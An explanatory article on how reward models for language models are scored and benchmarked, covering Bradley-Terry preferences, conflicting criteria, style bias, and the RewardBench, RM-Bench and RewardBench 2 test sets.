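# Evaluating reward models on conflicting and subtle preference criteria

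## Reward models, preference pairs and the basic scores

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Language model developers rely on these scores because people cannot grade every answer a model writes during training. Developers train the reward model once on human judgements and can then use it to grade as many answers as they like.

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds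 of answer more likely. The language model in this last step is usually called the policy model.

A policy model can drift towards odd text that scores well without being good, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the model's distance from its starting point. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty at 0.001 times that distance and suspected that such a small penalty might be unnecessary.

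Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without further training. The policy model writes N answers to one prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used values of N up to 405 in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*.

Some developers replace the reward model with an LLM judge, a language model given written instructions to compare or grade answers. Many benchmarks test both judges and reward models.

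### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). To build the reward model, developers take an existing language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these numbers to human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

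P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins 73% of judgements. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore means little on its own, and training does not make scores on different prompts comparable.

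Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the label. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from assumptions about how people choose. They assume that each answer has a fixed worth, and that a judge perceives this worth plus some random noise and picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. These assumptions are convenient, but they make people who consistently hold opposite views indistinguishable from one person who wavers.

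The predicted probabilities can still be accurate on average. Bai and colleagues compared them with their paid annotators' choices and found a very good match for reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness. Reward models also trained on judgements of harm were slightly underconfident.

### Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy

The simplest test of a reward model uses preference pairs that were not in its training data. The reward model scores both answers, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, and guessing gives 50%. A result far below 50% means that the reward model has learned some tendency that conflicts with the labels.

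Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which the one correct answer among N gets the highest score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/N. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) uses four answers per prompt, which lowers the guessing level to 25%, from 50% with pairs.

Accuracy on pairs does not determine how often a reward model picks the correct answer from four, because the three comparisons all use the correct answer's score and so are not independent. If they were independent, a model that scores the correct answer higher in 90% of pairs would pick it from four 73% of the time. A model that guesses at random picks the correct answer 25% of the time, but this would be 12.5% if the comparisons were independent.

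LLM judges need a slightly different procedure. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows the judge all the answers in shuffled order and asks for the best one. Malik and colleagues tried both this method and asking for a separate rating of each answer, and reported whichever worked better for each judge. So a judge may have seen the competing answers together, while an ordinary reward model scores each one alone.

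Neither kind of accuracy measures the size of the gap between the two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model that scored a correct description of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word at 4.47. This counts as a full win in pairwise accuracy, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.01 means the correct description has only a 50.25% probability of being preferred.

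### Three ways for a pair to be hard

A preference pair can be subtle. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and two answers consist of the same three sentences, except that one gives the year as 1989 and the other as 1988. The pair is difficult only because the answers differ by a single digit, and nobody who checks the date will dispute the label.

A criterion is one named respect in which people judge answers, such as truthfulness, safety or brevity. Two criteria conflict when a different answer is better on each. Suppose a user has lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it. One answer explains how to pick the lock, and the other recommends a locksmith. The lock-picking answer is more helpful, but the locksmith answer is more cautious. Somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts, because what each answer offers is already plain and closer reading won't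 settle which is better.

People can also disagree when they apply the same criterion. Say a user wants a toast for a retiring colleague, and one draft is sentimental while the other is teasing. A panel might split evenly between the two, even though everyone is judging whether the toast would be well received. A single label then records little more than which reader the developers happened to ask.

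A reward model may give two responses nearly equal scores because it missed a digit, because two criteria roughly balance, or because the people whose preferences it was trained on disagreed, and the scores do not distinguish these cases.

Real data mix all three. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's annotators on only about 63% of pairs. When Meta tested a reward model for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, accuracy on helpfulness was 80.7% on pairs where annotators had called one answer "significantly better" but only 54.7% on pairs where they saw almost no difference. This gap can't be attributed entirely to the reward model's weakness on subtle pairs, because the annotators also agreed with one another less on those pairs.

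One example from Bai and colleagues is both subtle and conflicted. A user asks how a US presidential election works. The answer labelled better is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. However, people wrote both answers, and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models, so their unfamiliarity with human writing may explain part of the failure.

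### Why one score forces a ranking

A single score can only place one answer above another or tie them, so it cannot represent an answer being better in one way and worse in another. Zeng and colleagues state that a single reward function can represent preferences only if they are complete, meaning that one answer in every pair is preferred, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

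In the filing cabinet example, suppose readers mark each answer out of five. The lock-picking answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and the locksmith answer gets 3 and 4. If helpfulness has weight w and caution has weight 1 − w, the lock-picking answer scores 2 + 3w and the locksmith answer scores 4 − w, so the lock-picking answer wins exactly when w is above one half. A reward model that gives a single score has to weight the criteria somehow, even if nobody chose the weights. The weights stop mattering only under dominance, where one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, an answer with 5 for helpfulness and 4 for caution would beat both of the others at any w strictly between 0 and 1.

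*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal single score as roughly a weighted sum of this kind, and points out that the training labels record which answer won but not which criterion decided it. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be detailed, training may raise the weight on detail even for prompts where detail is irrelevant.

Some reasonable rules for comparing answers cannot be expressed as a single score. For example, truthfulness might rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while safety ranks them B, C, A and brevity ranks them C, A, B. The rule "prefer the answer that wins on more criteria" then puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. An LLM judge that compares two answers at a time can produce this cycle, but a reward model that gives each answer one score cannot, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

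RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* generalizes the objection. The case for a single score relies on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy a few conditions. According to the lecture, human preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of those conditions, since they drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions. The theoretical argument is hard to fault, but its practical importance is less clear, because best-of-N sampling has to return one answer and some rule must pick it.

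### Reward models with several scores

A multi-objective reward model returns a separate score for each criterion. It learns from marks that people or language models gave for each criterion, and training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual marks. For the filing cabinet, it could return 5 and 2 for one answer and 3 and 4 for the other, so the conflict stays visible. Marks also record how large the difference between two answers is. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that a pair with marks of 1 and 5 and a pair with marks of 2 and 3 get the same label when developers reduce them to chosen and rejected.

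To rank answers, a model that predicts several scores must still combine them into one. Wang and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores. A small additional network reads the prompt and sets weights that add up to 1, so safety can count heavily for a risky request and lightly for a mathematics problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. The weights can be inspected, but the additional network learned them from ordinary preference pairs, so they can reproduce any compromise hidden in those labels.

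Ratings for each criterion are also scarcer than simple preferences, and Zhang and colleagues observe that multi-objective models often score worse as a result. In their best-of-N experiment, combining a separate multi-objective model with a single-score model did worse than using a single-score model alone. Training one shared network to produce both kinds of output did better than either. A larger reward model judged these results, so they are not direct evidence of what people prefer.

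### From separate datasets to RewardBench

Developers ran into conflicts between criteria before anyone had built a benchmark for them. In 2022 Bai and colleagues collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two "often stand in opposition to each other". For the helpfulness dataset, annotators asked for assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which then counted as the rejected one. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

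In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During Llama 2's training, Meta used the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This rule set a fixed order of priority instead of combining the scores in a weighted sum.

*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on preference pairs in four main sections and added older preference data at half weight. ArmoRM scored highest among the open models.

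| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected | ArmoRM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a weak model's answer | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer and a polished one that misses the question | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a useful answer and a needless refusal | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and faulty code, or a correct solution and a wrong one | 97.3% |

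The safety section contains subsets that reward opposite tendencies. Some prompts should be refused, while others only sound dangerous and should be answered. On one set of such prompts, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 80.5% where refusing was right and 41.6% where answering was right. UltraRM-13b leaned the other way, with 66.2% and 94.8%. The section can therefore expose a one-sided reward model even though each pair has a clear label and no conflict within it. An average can hide this bias. For example, stablelm-2-12b-chat averaged 82.6% on safety but scored 56.8% on the harmless prompts.

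The chat section drew the sharpest criticism. Many of its pairs set GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, against the far weaker Alpaca 7B, or an answer scored 10 against one scored 1. Liu and colleagues object that such pairs are easy to make but do not test small differences in content, and that a reward model can get them right by recognizing the style of a strong model. The objection fits the chat section better than RewardBench as a whole, since many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words), and Chat Hard includes fluent answers to a slightly different question. Still, the gap between the sections supports the objection. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard, and on the pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt it scored 31.3%, well below chance.

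## RM-Bench: small errors and misleading style

In most RM-Bench pairs (Liu et al., 2024), GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the worse one contains a verified error. This avoids RewardBench's contrast between strong and weak models. GPT-4o also rewrote every answer in three styles, so the error can appear in a terse answer or a polished one.

### Building the items

RM-Bench has 1,327 items: 129 in chat, 228 in code, 529 in maths and 441 in safety. The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, an older set of everyday instructions. Liu and colleagues removed 286 prompts that did not depend on facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?", and kept 519. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each, then a version with a factual error. Human annotators checked that the first answer was right and the second wrong, and the researchers dropped the prompts that failed either check, which were most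 of them. The paper's text gives 183 remaining chat items, but its table of statistics gives 129. The chat scores published in 2024 each correspond to a whole number of pairs only if there were 183 prompts, so the set probably shrank after the first evaluation.

For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each problem several times. The researchers checked the code with unit tests (short programs that run it on known cases) and the maths against known solutions, then kept one right and one wrong answer to each problem. Problems that GPT-4o always or never solved could not supply a pair, so the remaining items are ones it solved only some of the time in 2024, and many of the errors look reasonable.

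One coding prompt asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, with the false claim that it rounds halves away from zero. Python rounds halves to the nearest even integer, so the function returns 14. A maths prompt asks where tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The correct answer excludes x = 0, because arccos(0) is π/2, where the tangent is undefined. The wrong answer goes through similar steps but excludes x = 1 instead.

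The safety items form two conflicting subsets. In one, 157 harmless prompts sound alarming, such as a question about how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The correct answer explains how, and the wrong answer is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. In the other, 284 prompts are harmful, such as a request for help getting past a bank's security system. The correct answer is a refusal, and the wrong answer complies. GPT-4o wrote these refusals, but a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safeguards wrote the harmful answers, so differences in the two models' writing styles could still help a reward model identify the correct answer.

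The difference in every safety pair is obvious, because one response refuses and the other answers. As in RewardBench's safety section, a scorer that always favors refusals or always favors answers fails one of the subsets. The language model stablelm-2-12b-chat, used as a scorer, got 38.5% on the harmless prompts and 85.9% on the harmful ones. A Tulu model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, got 90.0% on the harmless prompts and 34.5% on the harmful ones. Researchers later used the same two subsets to test whether one steerable reward model could serve both goals.

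### The style matrix

Each answer has a concise version with only the key information, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold and lists). GPT-4o tends to write the formatted version by default. It removed the formatting to make the plain-text version, then summarized that to make the concise one. Each item has three correct answers and three wrong ones, which make nine pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

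| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the pairwise accuracy when both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Each level has three of the nine cells, so the average accuracy is the mean of the three levels.

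The Schrödinger's cat example shows how one reward model can pass at one level and fail at another. The correct description scored 4.48, only 0.01 more than a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding an empty closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the incorrect copy raised its score from 4.47 to 4.66. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct description only a 45.5% chance of being preferred to this longer version, which scored 0.18 points higher.

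Suppose a reward model adds c points for correctness and s points for each step up in style. The correct answer then leads by c on Normal pairs, by c + s or c + 2s on Easy pairs, and by c − s or c − 2s on Hard pairs. If c is zero, the model responds only to style, so its accuracy is about 100% on Easy pairs, 50% on Normal pairs and 0% on Hard pairs. These average 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average cannot distinguish a model that responds only to style from one with no preference.

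Hard accuracy distinguishes reward models that follow style from those that guess. Each level has nearly 4,000 pairs, far too many for guessing to produce a score of 20% or 30%. A reward model that scores that low is systematically choosing the wrong answer because of its style. One reward model in the 2024 tests, a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, came close to judging by style alone, with 87.0% on Easy, 54.2% on Normal and 15.5% on Hard. On harmful prompts where the refusal was the plainer of the two answers, it scored the harmful answer higher about 92% of the time.

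High Hard accuracy does not prove good judgement either. A scorer that always picked the plainer answer would get 0% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 100% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leaned that way, with 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. The three numbers have to be read together, because the average can rise while style bias gets worse. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines its representations of the words in an answer. On the small model Phi-3.5-mini, this raised the RM-Bench average from 58.0% to 59.8%, but Easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% while Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%.

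The style contrast also varies widely by domain. In chat, correct answers average 40 tokens when concise and 423 with Markdown. In code, they average 503 and 664, because the program takes up most of the space. The detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so even Normal accuracy does not fully control for length.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on Hard pairs. Nemotron-340B-Reward, with more than forty times as many parameters, averaged 69.5%. Skywork's average depended heavily on its 95.7% in safety, as it scored 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code. On Hard pairs, it scored 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Style explains only part of the weakness in code, because Skywork scored just 56.9% there when the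 two responses' styles matched.

Scoring each criterion separately did not solve the problem. Nemotron gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, so in principle extra length could raise the verbosity score without changing the correctness score. When Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In maths and code the two groups overlapped heavily, so a score labelled "correctness" does not necessarily detect errors.

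The training method made a modest difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model can still score an answer by how much more probable the answer became during training. On four datasets, these scores beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2.0 to 5.3 points. When the researchers left out the comparison with the original model, the DPO scores fell below those of the ordinary reward models on all four datasets.

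Scores rose sharply in 2025. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Annotators checked a small core of the data using search engines and other tools. LLM judges then labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The largest Llama version averaged 92.8% on RM-Bench and scored 86.5% on Hard. An experimental version, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, scored 96.0% and 93.5%.

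| Reward model | Year of the score | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 2024 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2025 | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 75.4% |
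| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |

LLM judges that write out their reasoning also improved on the 2024 results. The best one in the Skywork comparison, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, averaged 83.9%. Skywork's lead depends on more than its training data, since its Qwen3 and Llama versions of the same size used the same data but scored ten points apart.

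The 2025 scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024, because researchers averaged them differently. The original table gives the four domains equal weight, while the Skywork figures fit an average over all items, which gives more weight to maths and safety. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias, provides a way to check this for the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model. It reports Hard accuracy of 31.5% in chat, 55.3% in code, 49.0% in maths and 83.9% in safety. Equal weights give an average of 54.9%, and pooling the items gives 60.0%, close to the 59.7% in the Skywork table. This difference of about five points is too small to explain the jump from 46.6% to 86.5%, but it would reorder many closely ranked models.

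Overlap with the training data could matter more. RM-Bench takes its prompts from older public datasets, and public preference data may contain the same prompts. The BiasReducer researchers removed every pair in an earlier Skywork dataset that shared a prompt, or 13 consecutive words, with their test sets, which cut the dataset from 77,004 pairs to 66,850. The filter is broad, so many of the matches may be harmless. But Skywork-Reward-V2 was built starting from the same dataset, and it is impossible to tell from a high score alone how much of it comes from familiar prompts.

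Reward models trained on far less data still scored near the 2024 level in 2026. AdaJudge's best result was 71.1%, after training on about 40,500 preference pairs. RM-Bench was also still in regular use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) included it among five standard tests.

### Removing the preference for style

Two studies from September 2026 tried to correct the bias without collecting new human preferences. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed how much each training pair counts. They first trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs, using Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base. They then made many slightly altered copies of it and recorded how well each copy did on every training pair and on the three levels of RM-Bench. If the copies that do well on some training pair also tend to do well on Hard pairs, then giving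 that training pair more weight should raise Hard accuracy. The quantity they calculated, called a susceptibility, is

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the Hard pairs, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

where loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty and the covariance runs over the altered copies. A negative value means that extra weight on the training pair should lower the loss on Hard pairs. The researchers computed the same quantity for Easy and Normal pairs. They then solved for the set of weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrained the reward model with those weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

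Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall average barely moved. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy both ended up near 66%, so the reward model had almost stopped responding to style there. It had not become much better at finding errors, since Normal accuracy in chat rose by only 1.1 points. Hard accuracy in code stayed at 29%.

On harmless prompts that sound alarming, the change cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct answer was more elaborate than the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal no more than half as long. Their method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained.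 Those pairs had been teaching the reward model to prefer a real answer to a refusal, but the method had down-weighted them as if they reflected a preference for length.

A finer target with separate goals for each domain almost eliminated this side effect. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall average by 1.7, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, although the same weights also worked on larger and smaller Gemma models. All the gains on RM-Bench should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the improvement.

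BiasReducer leaves the training data alone and edits only the last layer of a finished reward model. This layer multiplies the model's internal description of an answer, a long list of numbers h, by a list of weights w, and the sum is the score. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, the method finds a direction C in which h tends to move when the attribute increases. It then removes part of the score's dependence on that direction:

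w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

At λ = 1 the edited score no longer correlates with the method's measure of the attribute. For each attribute, the researchers chose the λ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points. For a new test set, the method selects the attributes to correct from the answers and their scores, without using the preference labels.

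Average Hard accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% when the method could combine several edits. With the four domains weighted equally, it rose from 46.0% to 56.6%. Chat accuracy rose the most, from 26.1% to 44.8%, but was still below chance. The study's main results do not include Easy accuracy, so they don't show whether it fell as it did in *Patterning in Practice*.

The edits also affected training. The BiasReducer researchers trained two small policy models with the original and the edited version of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Judged quality was slightly higher with the edited version, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. Llama-3.2-3B also gave shorter answers with the edited reward model, and their judged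 quality was the same.

### A test from human votes

GPT-4o wrote and restyled most of RM-Bench's answers, so critics could call its style conflicts artificial. The BiasReducer researchers therefore built a second test, Arena-StyleConflict, from real answers and human votes. They started from a public collection of about 140,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and kept the English, single-question, code-free conversations in which the voter picked a clear winner. One answer had to be at least 1.3 times as long as the other and have at least as much Markdown. They then kept only the pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and sampled 1,000 of them.

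The five unedited reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs on average. Editing raised the average to 50.8%. RM-Mistral-7B improved most, from 20.3% to 56.1%.

The low starting scores show that these reward models often favor the longer answer when people prefer the shorter one. The improvement is harder to interpret because the shorter answer is correct in every pair, so a scorer that always picked it would get 100%. A fair test of judgement would also include pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, to check that accuracy on those had not dropped.

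Keeping only the pairs where the shorter answer won also raises the share of mistaken votes. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer answer is better in 70% of comparisons and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 34% of the votes, 27% because it is better and 7% by mistake. About a fifth of the pairs in the test would have the wrong label, twice the rate in the full collection. The error rate rises like this whenever longer answers are usually better and a test keeps only the exceptions.

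### When users want length and formatting

People often prefer longer answers. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across public preference datasets. A detailed answer can cover what a short one leaves out, and headings help a reader find things. On this view, a reward model that favors longer answers has learned a real user preference, and RM-Bench penalizes it for that.

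A reward model can reflect a real human preference for length without getting a low Hard score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, length is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If they choose a correct answer over a wrong one in the same style 90% of the time, correctness is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20 points. The short correct answer then leads the long wrong one by 1.79 points and should win 86% of the time. A reward model with exactly these values would rank every Hard pair correctly. Hard accuracy drops below 50% only when style outweighs correctness in most pairs, as it did in the cat example.

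Whether style should ever outweigh correctness depends on the prompt. It is hard to see how it could in maths or code, where neat headings don't fix a program that returns the wrong number. The 2024 Skywork model's scores of 28.4% and 30.7% on Hard pairs in these domains are therefore failures. Preferring a long refusal of a harmless question about a video game is also a failure.

The objection is stronger in chat, where a Hard pair may compare a correct 40-token answer with a formatted answer of nearly 500 tokens that contains one factual error. Someone who asks how to look after houseplants might find a full guide with one wrong Latin name more useful than two flawless sentences. Accuracy and completeness conflict in such a pair, and RM-Bench always labels the accurate answer as better. That rule is sensible for testing factual reliability, but a low Hard score in chat may partly reflect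 a different, defensible weighting of the two criteria. Normal accuracy mostly avoids this problem because neither answer has an advantage in style.

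## RewardBench 2: one correct answer among four, and questions with several

The Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench 2 in 2025 with the University of Washington and the company Cohere. About 70% of its prompts are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots, and its answers come from 20 language models or from human writers. RM-Bench, by contrast, takes its prompts from older public datasets and most of its answers from GPT-4o. Malik and colleagues compared the RewardBench 2 prompts with 20 widely used tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. They wanted scores that would predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling and in training.

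Using answers from a mix of models keeps the comparison between reward models fair. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank its own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, so a benchmark with answers from a single model family would favor reward models built on that family.

### Six domains

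RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. In every domain except Ties, an item has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Items | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | They respond to a slightly different prompt | Spot checks of the method only |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | GPT-4o with a rubric, then people |
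| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong result | Majority vote among models, then people |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint added to the prompt | A program, then people |
| Ties | 102 | They are plainly false, while several other answers are right | People |

Language models made some of the factual errors unprompted, and made others because the researchers asked for subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Reward models had more trouble with the unprompted errors than with the requested ones. GPT-4o wrote all the errors in RM-Bench's chat items on request, so those errors may be easier to detect than the ones a reward model encounters in use.

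The precise instruction items add a constraint such as "use an emoji at the end of every sentence". Criteria can then conflict, because a dull answer might obey the constraint while a much better one ignores it. Malik and colleagues write that it is unclear which should win. They avoided the question by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, so that quality would be about equal, and by removing the constraints that hurt quality most, such as one requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The remaining items are subtle but contain little conflict.

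Malik and colleagues similarly avoided disputes in the safety items. They took the prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a language model should decline a request, and left out categories on which developers disagree, such as subjective questions. In each item, one answer declines at least in part and the other three comply. A scorer that always preferred refusals would do well on these items but fail the harmless prompts in RM-Bench and the first RewardBench.

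### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having four answers to choose from instead of two, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

Suppose a reward model recognizes the correct answer on a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

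with two answers: k + (1 − k)/2

with four answers: k + (1 − k)/4

Malik and colleagues published both scores for 17 reward models they had trained. They made three of these deliberately bad by swapping labels in the training data. The other 14 average 82.9% on the first RewardBench, which gives k = 65.9%. Guessing on the remaining 34.1% of items adds 17.1 points with two answers and 8.5 with four, so the format alone would lower the average to 74.4%. The actual average on RewardBench 2 is 63.8%. On this calculation, the lower chance level explains 8.5 of the 19.2 points lost, a little under half.

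The calculation assumes that a reward model either reliably picks the correct answer or guesses at random. A model that is usually right on each item, but not always, would lose more than the calculation predicts, since each extra wrong answer is another chance for an error. If the three comparisons were independent, 82.9% on pairs would become 57.0% with four answers, which is lower than the models' actual score. The format could therefore account for anything from under half of the drop to all of it. Scoring each RewardBench 2 item against just one of its wrong answers would separate the effect of the format from that of harder material.

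Among domains with the same format, the material clearly affects scores. For example, the best reward model of 2025 scored 98.4% in Focus and 66.3% on precise instructions.

### The Ties score

"Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties domain tests both requirements. For each prompt, define

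gap = lowest score of a right answer − highest score of a wrong answer

spread = highest score of a right answer − lowest score of a right answer

The ranking condition is gap > 0, which means that all the right answers outrank all the wrong ones. The margin condition is gap > spread. Malik and colleagues combine the two in a weighted score, in outline

Ties score = w × (share of prompts with gap > 0) + (1 − w) × (share of prompts with gap > spread)

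Their paper does not state the weight w. The spread is never negative, so any prompt that meets the margin condition also meets the ranking condition.

Suppose one reward model scores the right answers red, green and violet at 5.0, 4.7 and 4.4, and the wrong answers brown and grey at 2.9 and 2.0. The gap is 4.4 − 2.9 = 1.5 and the spread is 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6, so it meets both conditions. Another model scores red at 6.0, green at 4.8 and violet at 3.5, with the same scores for brown and grey. All its right answers still outrank the wrong ones, but the gap is 0.6 and the spread is 2.5, so it fails the margin condition.

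Both reward models would pick red in best-of-N sampling, but they would have different effects when used to train a policy model. The model that fails adds 0.6 points when a policy model switches from brown to violet, and 2.5 when it switches from violet to red. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give red a 92% chance of being preferred to violet, and violet only a 65% chance of being preferred to brown. Training on them would reward a policy model more for always saying "red" than for being correct. Malik and colleagues included the margin condition to detect this problem.

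The test works for reward models with very different score ranges, because adding a constant to every score changes neither the gap nor the spread, and doubling every score doubles both.

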